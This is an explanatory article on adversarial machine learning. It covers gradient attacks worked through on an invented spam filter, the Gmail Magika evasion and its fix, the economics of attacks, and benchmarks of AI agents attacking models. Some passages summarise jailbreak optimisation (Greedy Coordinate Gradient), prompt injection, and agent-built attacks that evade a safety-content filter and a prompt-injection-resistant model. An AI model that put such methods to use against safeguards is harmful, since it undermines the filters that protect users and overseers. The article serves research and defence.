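# How attacks on machine-learning systems move from research into real use, and why some industries are hit first

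## What adversarial examples are and what counts as a real attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail and how developers can prevent it. The field centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately chosen or altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Researchers have built them for models that handle images, text, speech, video and network traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 preprints on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Yet confirmed cases of criminals using the methods in those papers are rare, while cruder manipulation of models is common in some industries and almost unknown in others.

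Research on adversarial examples began before the work on neural networks that made it famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004 and 2005, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a simple spam filter and leave it readable. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar weakness in image-recognition networks and introduced the name "adversarial examples". A group around Biggio independently published a related method in the same year.

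### How a computed attack works

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. It receives the input as a list of numbers called features. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels square, has 784 features, one brightness value for each pixel. Developers set the model's parameters, θ, by training, which adjusts them to reduce a loss, L(θ, x, y). The loss is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability for the input x. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's answer switches from one class to another. An attacker who wants a wrong answer has to move the input across this boundary.

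The gradient of the loss shows which way to go. In training, developers compute how the loss would change if they changed the parameters. An attacker can leave the parameters alone and compute how the loss would change with each feature of the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

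$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here ε is the most that any one feature may change. The sign function keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative, so nearly every feature moves up or down by the full ε.

An invented spam filter with two features shows the arithmetic. Let x₁ measure how closely an email's wording resembles known spam, and x₂ how closely it resembles ordinary mail, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ and blocks the email if this score is above zero. A spam email at (0.6, 0.7) scores 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4, so the filter blocks it. The loss rises if x₁ falls and x₂ rises, so the signs of its gradient are −1 and +1. With ε = 0.1, the attacker moves the email to (0.5, 0.8). The new score is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, and the email gets through. Spammers do much the same thing by guesswork when they pad their messages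 with innocent words.

In this example, a change of 0.1 per feature moved the score by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes (3 + 2). With more features the sum grows, although no single feature moves any further. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness of large models by this effect, in which many tiny changes that push the score the same way add up to a big one. They tested the explanation on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

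Random noise is far less effective than computed changes, because its effects on the model's output mostly cancel out. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Computed changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

A single step works well only where the boundary is close to straight. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their work on defences:

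$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, α is the step size, and Π moves the input back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step goes too far. For the spam email, with α = 0.04 and the same limit of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.56, 0.74) and a score of 0.2. The second leads to (0.52, 0.78), which is on the boundary. The third would reach (0.48, 0.82), which is over the limit, so Π moves it back to (0.50, 0.80). The one-step attack ended at the same point because this boundary is a straight line. A neural network's boundary curves, and the extra steps let the attack follow the curve.

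Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

Both methods fix the size of the change and look for the one that does the most damage. Szegedy and colleagues had instead started with a chosen wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it. An attack that aims at one wrong label is called targeted, and one that accepts any error is untargeted. The distinction matters in practice because a spammer needs only "not spam", while an impostor at a border gate may have to pass for one specific person.

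### What the attacker knows, and when they strike

All of this requires the model's parameters, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. NIST describes white-box tests as a way to examine a system against the worst case, but concedes that they rest on very strong assumptions. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and see outputs, but that can be enough. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can change an input slightly, see how the score changes, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the decision boundary, which is slower. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows what task the system performs and has some idea of which features it uses. Without that knowledge, the attacker could not choose a sensible change.

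A transfer attack avoids most of the queries. The attacker computes an adversarial example on their own model and uses it against someone else's. When Szegedy and colleagues tested this between six small digit classifiers, the share of examples that also fooled a second model ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. An attacker who cannot test the result does not know where in that range their pair of models falls.

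These are all evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false. Prompt injection targets language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. An attacker can place an instruction in a web page or an email to do something the user never asked for, and the model may follow it. The attacker doesn't need a gradient to do this. NIST lists evasion among attacks on predictive AI, prompt injection among attacks on generative AI, and poisoning under both.

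### A small change, or any input meant to cause an error

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "adversarial example". In the narrow sense, it means a correctly classified input plus a small, computed change. Goodfellow and colleagues used the term that way in 2014, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still calls small, imperceptible perturbations the "classical" kind. In the broad sense, it means any input an attacker supplies to cause an error, regardless of how it looks or how the attacker found it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued for the broad sense in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018).

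Gilmer and colleagues started from what attackers need and looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could tell from the original. They did not find a compelling one. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a re-filmed television screen. Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant needs a sound that does not arouse suspicion, but it need not resemble any particular recording. A spammer can write anything that gets the advertisement across, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera.

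"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" criticises the field's favourite example, a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets an ordinary input wrong. Every defence it surveyed was vulnerable to this attack because each had a non-zero error rate.

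An experiment supports the argument. Mądry and colleagues had trained a digit classifier that kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest small-change attacks. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit legible, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the model's parameters. Digits are a toy problem, but protection against small changes gave no protection here against large, obvious ones.

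Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in the same paper. He thought the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Gradient-based attacks do well on all three. The narrow sense is also easier to measure, since two laboratories can compare error rates at the same ε. The broad sense is awkward because it depends on intent. A blurred photograph of a passport is an adversarial example only if the applicant blurred it on purpose, even though an accidental blur could produce identical pixels.

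The broad sense is still the better fit for a study of crime, because a fraudster has no reason to prefer a subtle method to a crude one that works. But whether adversarial examples have appeared in the wild, meaning against a system whose owner did not agree to the attack, depends on which sense is used.

There are almost no reports of real attacks in the narrow sense, meaning those that use adversarial examples. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples or gradient computations. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect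 network intrusions, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it freely. The lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it may seem, because small perturbations are meant to escape notice and an incident database contains only what somebody noticed.

In the broad sense, adversarial examples have clearly been used in real attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain, and found that the people behind them had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. NIST lists these pages as real-world evasion, along with people who wore masks and wigs in front of face-recognition systems. But in the same document, NIST defines an adversarial example by its similarity to an original sample, and wearing a wig is not a small, computed change to a sample.

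The line between the two senses is not perfectly sharp either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This attacker computes no gradients but follows nearly the same procedure as one who does.

### Five levels of evidence

A second source of confusion is the word "real". *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) observes that the field has no systematic framework for deciding how realistic an attack is. Writers use "real-world" for a printed sticker in a laboratory and for a fraud that ended in court. A scale of five levels keeps such cases apart:

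1. Researchers fool a model that they run themselves.
2. Researchers fool a system that is in production use.
3. Someone with a real aim tries to fool a deployed system in the wild.
4. Such an attempt fools the model.
5. Such an attempt brings the attacker a gain or does someone harm.

Most of the literature is at level one, which is weak evidence about deployed systems. Ordinary image compression can erase a subtle perturbation before the image reaches the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made one component of a driving system miss more than 70% of objects, but could still fail to affect the car's behaviour when tracking, planning and control were also running.

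Level two is stronger evidence because the attack has worked against a real product, but it does not show that anyone other than researchers would use it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE, and created a separate category for attacks that academics had carried out without malice, some on production systems. NIST makes the same distinction. Researchers have evaded Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, but NIST says these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

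From level three upward, the attacker is real. The identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020. That figure belongs at level three because it does not include how many people got through. The phishing pages are harder to place. They left the detector unsure but did not fool it, and doubtful pages went to human analysts, so even a page that had fooled the model might have gone no further. Level five needs evidence of consequences, which usually comes from a court or the victim. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud. None of the works cited here documents a gradient-based attack above level two.

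## The steps from a published attack to one that works on a deployed system

Most published attacks have fooled only a researcher's own model. Someone who wants to use such an attack against a real service has six things to do:

1. Find a weakness in a model.
2. Keep the altered input valid, so that a malicious file still runs or a spam message still makes sense.
3. Get enough access to the target to compute or test the change.
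4. Get past the whole system, including the parts that don't use machine learning.
5. Make the attack cheap to repeat.
6. Turn the wrong output into money or some other aim.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, follows an attack through most of these steps. The researchers, all then at Google or Google DeepMind, got a malicious file past Gmail's malware scanning. Gmail's team had given permission in advance, the researchers sent the file only to their own account, and Google has since changed the system so that the attack no longer works.

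### Finding a weakness

This step stops almost no attackers. Gmail handles billions of emails a day, and running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so it scans them in three stages. A fast scanner first looks for features of known malware. A router then identifies the attachment's file type. Finally, a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs, examines the attachment closely.

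Part of the router is Magika, a neural network that Google trained to recognise file types. According to Google, it allows specialised scanners to examine 11% more files than the older rules did. It also gives attackers a new way to evade detection. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the router sends it to a scanner that isn't built to find malicious PDFs. An attacker who can fool Magika therefore avoids the harder job of fooling the PDF scanner.

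Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the start, the middle and the end. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can't change it by a small fraction the way the fast gradient sign method changes a pixel. There are 391,680 ways to change one of these bytes and about 77 billion ways to change two, which is too many to try one by one.

Attacks on language models face the same problem, because text consists of separate words and word fragments. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that finds a string of text that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The method uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would help most, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats. The trial runs matter because the gradient estimates the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole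 word is a large one. Nasr and colleagues applied the method to bytes instead of words, and changed bytes already in the file instead of adding new ones at the end. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify about 90% of 1,130 files covering 113 types.

### Keeping the altered input valid

A program may not start if even one byte is wrong, whereas an image with altered pixels still opens. The researchers deliberately ignored this problem in that first test, so many of the files would probably have been useless to an attacker. A working attack depends on two pieces of software besides Magika. The victim's operating system has to recognise the file type, usually from the first few bytes, and the program that opens the file has to be able to read its structure.

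To keep the files working, Nasr and colleagues changed only "blind spots", bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in a comment. They tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Office documents and JavaScript. With 13 changed bytes the attack fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes it succeeded on every file type. Keeping the files valid therefore made this attack only a little harder. However, the researchers didn't confirm that the malware still worked in every format, only in the files used for their Gmail demonstration.

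Turning a published attack into a working one is harder when the target is a malware detector that reads a list of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) used language models to choose changes to the list, and more than 99.2% of malicious samples evaded detection within 20 attempts. But an attacker then has to make each of those changes in the app itself and keep the app running.

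### Getting access

Many attacks that would otherwise work fail because most companies keep the parameters of their security models private. Magika was an exception, because Google had released it as open-source software, parameters included, and Gmail was using the same parameters. Nasr and colleagues suspected this and checked by sending several files through Gmail, which treated them as the public version would have. This gave them white-box access to one part of Gmail without breaking into anything. They could compute the whole attack on their own machines, where Gmail could not detect repeated failures.

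### Getting past the whole system

A deployed model is rarely the only check an attack must pass. Gmail's interface refuses a file called sample.exe, so Magika never receives it. A file whose name ends in .pdf appears to go straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika would classify it. To get their malicious PDF to Magika, Nasr and colleagues had to remove the extension from its name. They also had to choose a file that popular antivirus products did not recognise and get it past older, rule-based tools for identifying file types, after which Gmail delivered it.

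That result is for one file. The 90% figure applies only to Magika, and the study gives no success rate for the complete attack. Without its filename extension, the PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have to restore the extension by hand, and some people would hesitate to open a file without one.

Driving systems pose the same difficulty, since an attack that fools one component may not change what the car does. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports attacks on three complete driving systems. Attacks meant to make the vehicle stop often worked on more than one system, but those with other aims needed more tailoring to each.

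### How Google fixed the problem

The obvious defense was for Gmail to use a different model from the public one. Nasr and colleagues tested this by training more versions of Magika from different random starting points. Changing ten bytes had fooled the public model about 90% of the time. When changes designed to fool one version were tried on another, the success rate fell to 35%.

An attacker can win most of that back by training several models and looking for one change that fools them all. In the notation used for the fast gradient sign method, this means choosing an altered file x′ that raises the average loss over N models:

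$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta_i, x', y)$$

A change that works on many similar models probably exploits something they have in common, so it is more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen. With enough similar models, the success rate came close to the white-box level. The researchers also tried reading the bytes from secret positions in the file as a defense, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 models could still achieve a success rate above 90%.

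Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples to the training data, reduced accuracy on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered fifteen. At Gmail's scale, even a small drop means a very large number of misrouted files.

Scrambling the file before the model reads it worked better. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a common encryption method that uses a secret key to scramble data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds. The researchers trained a private version of Magika on files that had gone through a single round. An attacker without the key can only train models on files scrambled with other keys, and changes that fool those models mostly fail on the real one. More rounds scrambled the files so much that the model's accuracy dropped sharply, but one round left it largely intact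 and added less than a microsecond per file. In the final test, an attacker who trained 512 models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail.

The fall from 90% to 20% matters more than the rise from 13 bytes to 50. Nobody looks at the individual bytes of an attachment, so a malware author can change 50 almost as easily as 13. Nasr and colleagues accept that the number of bytes doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort. The fix removed the advantage that the open release had given attackers, but the researchers say an attacker could still get through with many trial files or with the secret key.

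### Making the attack cheap to repeat

An attack that needs an expert for each new target is unlikely to spread. In ordinary hacking, packaged tools such as Metasploit solve this problem by providing ready-made exploits for many common software flaws.

Academic code is often hard to run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched for published defences against adversarial examples and found 211 suitable papers with public code. They got the code from 46 of them to run. Most of the rest still didn't work after a few hours' effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. Although this code was for defences, an attacker who starts from published attack code can expect similar trouble.

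Some of the best-known packaged tools in this field protect people from machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) describes perturbations as tools that can serve good or bad ends. One of its examples is a method by Salman and colleagues that alters a photo imperceptibly before its owner posts it. If someone later edits the photo with an image generator, the result looks unrealistic.

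Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from a group at the University of Chicago, let artists use this kind of protection without knowing anything about gradients. The artist opens a picture in the program, which computes a perturbation and saves an altered copy. Glaze is meant to prevent style mimicry, in which someone trains an image generator further on one artist's work. The altered picture looks nearly the same to people, but the features an image model computes from it resemble those of a different style, so a generator trained on such pictures learns the wrong style.

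Nightshade is a poisoning attack. It might give a picture of a dog the features of a cat, so that a generator trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when someone asks for dogs. Its developers reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt the output for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. People have downloaded the two programs millions of times, which makes them probably the most widely distributed use of computed perturbations. But the download count doesn't show how many pictures people have protected or whether any company's model has been damaged.

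The protection can also be removed. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, a 2024 paper, Hönig and colleagues found that simple techniques such as enlarging a picture with ordinary software could defeat Glaze and similar tools. LightShed, a method that another group presented in 2025, learns to recognise the perturbation and subtract it. Its developers reported that it detected pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time. Packaging the perturbations as ready-made tools made them easy to apply, but it also let researchers generate as many examples as they needed to learn how to remove them.

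### AI agents that carry out attacks

An AI agent that can read a paper, write the code and run the attack would let people with far less expertise carry out attacks. The published version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how close agents had come to this by asking them to alter images so that a defended classifier would get them wrong. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises, but only 37% of defences taken from real research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two did almost equally well on the exercises.

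The earlier version of the study shows where agents got stuck. Its best agent on real code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to complete four tasks in order for each of 51 defences:

| Task | Defences for which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image in a usable form | 31 |
| Rewrite the model so that it has a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to an attack with many steps | 11 |

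Half of the 40 failures came at the first task, which is mostly ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. These results date from the first half of 2025, several generations of models ago, and current agents can probably do better.

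Two other tests from 2025 gave agents more help or easier targets. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) set agents 70 exercises in attacking AI systems with black-box access, including 12 on evasion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43 at least once in ten tries. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs the exercises. Each exercise also has a known solution, which a real target may not have.

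*AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent based on GPT-4o could carry out attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data. The agent completed every attack on 20 services the researchers had built, at an average cost of $0.627 per run. In one type of attack, its accuracy was within about 1% of a human expert's. The researchers had given it starter scripts and step-by-step guidance. A general-purpose agent with the same scripts but without the guidance completed only 26.3% of the work, which means that much of the expertise still came from the researchers.

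More recent agents can improve the attacks themselves. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents 33 published attack methods and a program for scoring new ones, then left them to write, test and revise their own. The best new method got past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's model for filtering unsafe content, in 80% of test cases, compared with 48% for the best published method. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 100%, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting known methods, and new ideas were rare. All of these attacks needed white-box access, so agents of this kind reduce the expertise an attacker needs but don't help one who can't obtain a model's parameters.

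Agents are also making other kinds of attack easier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early test in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known software flaws that nobody had yet patched. In June 2026, a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko listed a score of 93.1% for GPT-5.5 on CVE-Bench, which uses 40 critical flaws in web software. These tests can't be compared directly with *AutoAdvExBench*, but an attacker with an AI agent may well have more success against an unpatched website than against a defended classifier.

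### Turning a wrong output into money

A misclassified file is worth nothing by itself. Nasr and colleagues stopped when the PDF reached their second account. A criminal would still need someone to open it, malware that worked on that person's computer, and a way to make money from stolen data or a locked machine. Fooling Magika saves only the work of disguising malware from a specialised scanner, and whether that justifies the effort depends on how much work other methods take.

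In some software, an attacker needs far fewer steps to turn a flaw into money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer cryptocurrency, so an attacker who finds a mistake in one may be able to take the funds directly. Anthropic tested ten AI models on 405 smart-contract problems. Together, they produced working exploits for 207 of the problems, worth $550.1 million in simulated thefts.

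Some of those flaws may have appeared in the models' training data, so Anthropic ran a separate test on contracts that attackers had exploited only after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Three of the models together produced exploits for 19 of these contracts (55.8%), worth up to $4.6 million. This work doesn't involve adversarial examples, but it suggests that people who can automate attacks will look first at systems where success pays immediately.

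### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Google's open release of Magika made the attack on Gmail easier, but it also let researchers study and repair the weakness. Magika's developers had said publicly that it was not designed to withstand attacks and that they looked forward to seeing adversarial examples. The argument for publication is that someone will look for the weakness anyway, and the owner is better off hearing about it from a researcher.

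Published attacks have also shown that many defences didn't work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, how Athalye and colleagues defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and how Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen they tested. The inventors of these defences had thought they were sound, and companies might have relied on them if the attacks had not been made public.

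Attack methods are easy to reuse. Zou and colleagues designed Greedy Coordinate Gradient for language models, and two years later it worked on a file-type classifier with modest changes. A criminal could have made the same adaptation. Because of this risk, Nasr and colleagues published the code for their defence but withheld the code for their attack, which universities can request.

Two experiments suggest that running code helps an automated attacker more than a written description does. When Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the paper describing a successful attack on a defence, its success rate hardly improved. *Claudini* gave its agents working code instead. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a remaining loss of 0.12 (lower is better) with the full library of published methods, but only 2.12 when it started with Greedy Coordinate Gradient alone, even though it could search the internet. The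 models in the two experiments were about a year apart, which may explain part of the difference. *Claudini* released all the attacks its agents had found, arguing that developers should test their defences against them.

So far, the evidence favours publishing attacks. Researchers can point to broken defences and a repaired product, while the record contains no confirmed crimes using these methods. But the record is incomplete, and the balance could change as AI agents get better at using published code. It also depends on whether anyone can repair the weakness. Google could protect Gmail's users by replacing one model on its own servers. Artists who have used Glaze or Nightshade can't update the copies of their pictures that other people have already downloaded, so a published method for removing the protection can work on all of those copies.

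## Payoff: when an attack is worth its cost

The payoff of an attack is what it earns minus what it costs, compared with the easiest other way to achieve the same goal. A criminal who could fool Magika might still have no reason to do so, because malware authors already have packers, cheap programs that disguise a file's contents. Edward Raff and colleagues point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that packing is an easier way past antivirus software than an attack computed on a model.

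### A model of the attacker's choice

An expected-value model makes this comparison explicit. It is only an illustration, since researchers have rarely measured its terms for attacks on machine learning.

$$V = N(qG - c - dS) - F$$

V is the profit an attacker can expect from a whole campaign. The other terms are:

- N, the number of attempts
- q, the chance that an attempt succeeds
- G, the gain from each success
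- c, the cost of each attempt
- d, the chance of getting caught, and S, the sanction that follows
- F, the one-off cost of preparing the attack, including expert time

An attacker who cares only about profit will choose an attack if its V is positive and higher than that of the easiest alternative.

Suppose a phisher can get past a filter with either a crude trick or an optimised attack. The numbers here are invented, and dS is zero.

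| | Crude attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (q) | 2% | 2.5% |
| Gain per success (G) | $50 | $50 |
| Cost per attempt (c) | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| One-off cost (F) | $500 | $20,000 |
| Average profit per attempt, before F | $0.80 | $1.05 |
| V at 10,000 attempts | $7,500 | −$9,500 |
| V at 78,000 attempts | $61,900 | $61,900 |
| V at 200,000 attempts | $159,500 | $190,000 |

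The optimised attack earns 25 cents more per attempt than the crude one but costs $19,500 more to prepare, so it becomes more profitable only after 19,500 / 0.25 = 78,000 attempts. It breaks even at about 19,000 attempts, but between those two points the phisher would still make more money with the crude attack. Researchers who show that an attack could make money have therefore not shown that anyone would choose it.

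The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If someone sold the optimised attack as a ready-made tool for $1,000, it would become more profitable than the crude attack after 2,000 attempts. If each success were worth $5,000, this would happen after 780 attempts, even at the original price. A better filter could also lower the threshold by making the crude attack unprofitable. If it cut the crude attack's success rate to 0.3% and didn't affect the optimised attack, the crude attack would lose five cents per attempt, and the phisher would switch as soon as the optimised attack made a profit.

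An attack also has to last long enough to reach the threshold. A phisher who makes 500 attempts a day needs 156 days to reach 78,000. If the filter's owner retrains the model every 90 days and this defeats the optimised attack, the phisher gets only 45,000 attempts. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining for this reason. An optimised attack is therefore most attractive when the attacker can reuse it many times, on many targets, before anyone fixes the weakness.

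### Evidence from ordinary cybercrime

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) supports this emphasis on scale. Financially motivated criminals have limited gains and must make a profit on average, so they need methods that stay cheap across a large population or an efficient way to find the people worth attacking. Security engineers have traditionally assumed that they must protect a system against every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one gap. Herley argues that this assumption suits high-security systems but not financially motivated crime against two billion internet users.

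*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, uses this argument to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite careless habits. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally be able to get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. In the model's terms, c is high and q is low, so the attack loses money even though some accounts are easy to break into.

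Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people, so a targeted attacker can make up the difference only by choosing victims worth much more than average. This requires wealth to be concentrated in a few people and visible to outsiders.

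Adversarial examples can also be scalable or targeted. A trick that gets any phishing page past a filter is scalable, while a disguise that makes one impostor pass for one account holder is targeted, because the impostor has to start again for the next account. A computed attack can be either. Once the software exists, each new adversarial example may cost very little, but if the attacker has to adapt the software to every new system, much of F becomes a cost per target.

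The best data on how criminals deal with preparation costs come from attacks on ordinary software. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, started from the observation that mass attackers on the web used about 100 of some 50,000 known software flaws. They proposed that an attacker who already has a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, will put off building another until the old one stops earning enough. Their model gives the best time to wait before introducing the new exploit:

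$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,M\right)$$

C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, and M is the number of additional machines the exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which owners repair their machines, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The wait is longer when C is higher and shorter when M is larger. A second flaw in the same version of a program gives access to no new machines, so M is zero and the attacker has little reason to develop an exploit for it.

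Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, with up to three years of attacks on each. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the later one used the same flaw. Attackers mostly used one exploit per software version and preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. A second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, put the typical life of an exploit at two years.

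The main exception fits the theory. Attackers exploited two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but the second exploit was a rearranged copy of the first's code, so it took almost no work to develop. The results for server software were less clear.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that work-aversion is not the only possible explanation. Few people may have the skill to write exploits, or criminals may struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The researchers doubt that skill is the bottleneck, because many sellers compete in underground markets. Their regressions explain only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Their 2013 data concern software flaws and are not direct evidence about machine learning.

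Still, a phisher whose crude trick works on today's filters is in much the same position as a criminal with a working exploit, and will probably keep using it. Allodi and colleagues assumed that keeping an old exploit working costs very little, because software can disguise it again within minutes. Their theory suggests that phishers would need something new if filters could catch every variant of a crude trick.

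Other attackers do not operate at mass scale. Criminals who attack chip-and-PIN cards, which requires physical access, update their methods quickly. Some groups, including those working for governments, prepare an attack for one valuable target and may not care about profit. The gain G can be intelligence, publicity or a reputation among other hackers, and an attacker who values it highly enough will pay for an attack that no ordinary fraudster would consider.

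### The cost of expert time

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a 2021 contest that gives some idea of what attacking a model takes in practice. The company supplied seven phishing detectors and ten artificial phishing pages. Contestants, who had black-box access, had to alter each page so that every detector gave it a less than 10% chance of being phishing, while the page still looked identical in a browser. Each page that got past a detector earned one point, for a maximum of 70, and ties went to whoever sent the fewest queries.

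Four of the nine contestants got full marks, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. CUJO AI's testers had needed about 5,000, even though they knew something about how the detectors worked. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the teams in first and third place had relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, considered a transfer attack, which required training copies of the detectors on the answers to many queries. But another team already had full marks with 343 queries, and a single complete submission used 70, so a transfer attack would have needed too many queries to compete. Kaspersky's team instead tried disguises they had seen in real phishing pages and adjusted them according to the detectors' scores, relying by their own account on expertise "and pure chance".

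The contest's scoring penalised methods that need many queries, so its results don't prove that expertise beats optimisation. A criminal who can send queries for free might choose one of those methods. But sending many queries didn't make up for lacking a good idea: one contestant sent 110,222 and scored three points.

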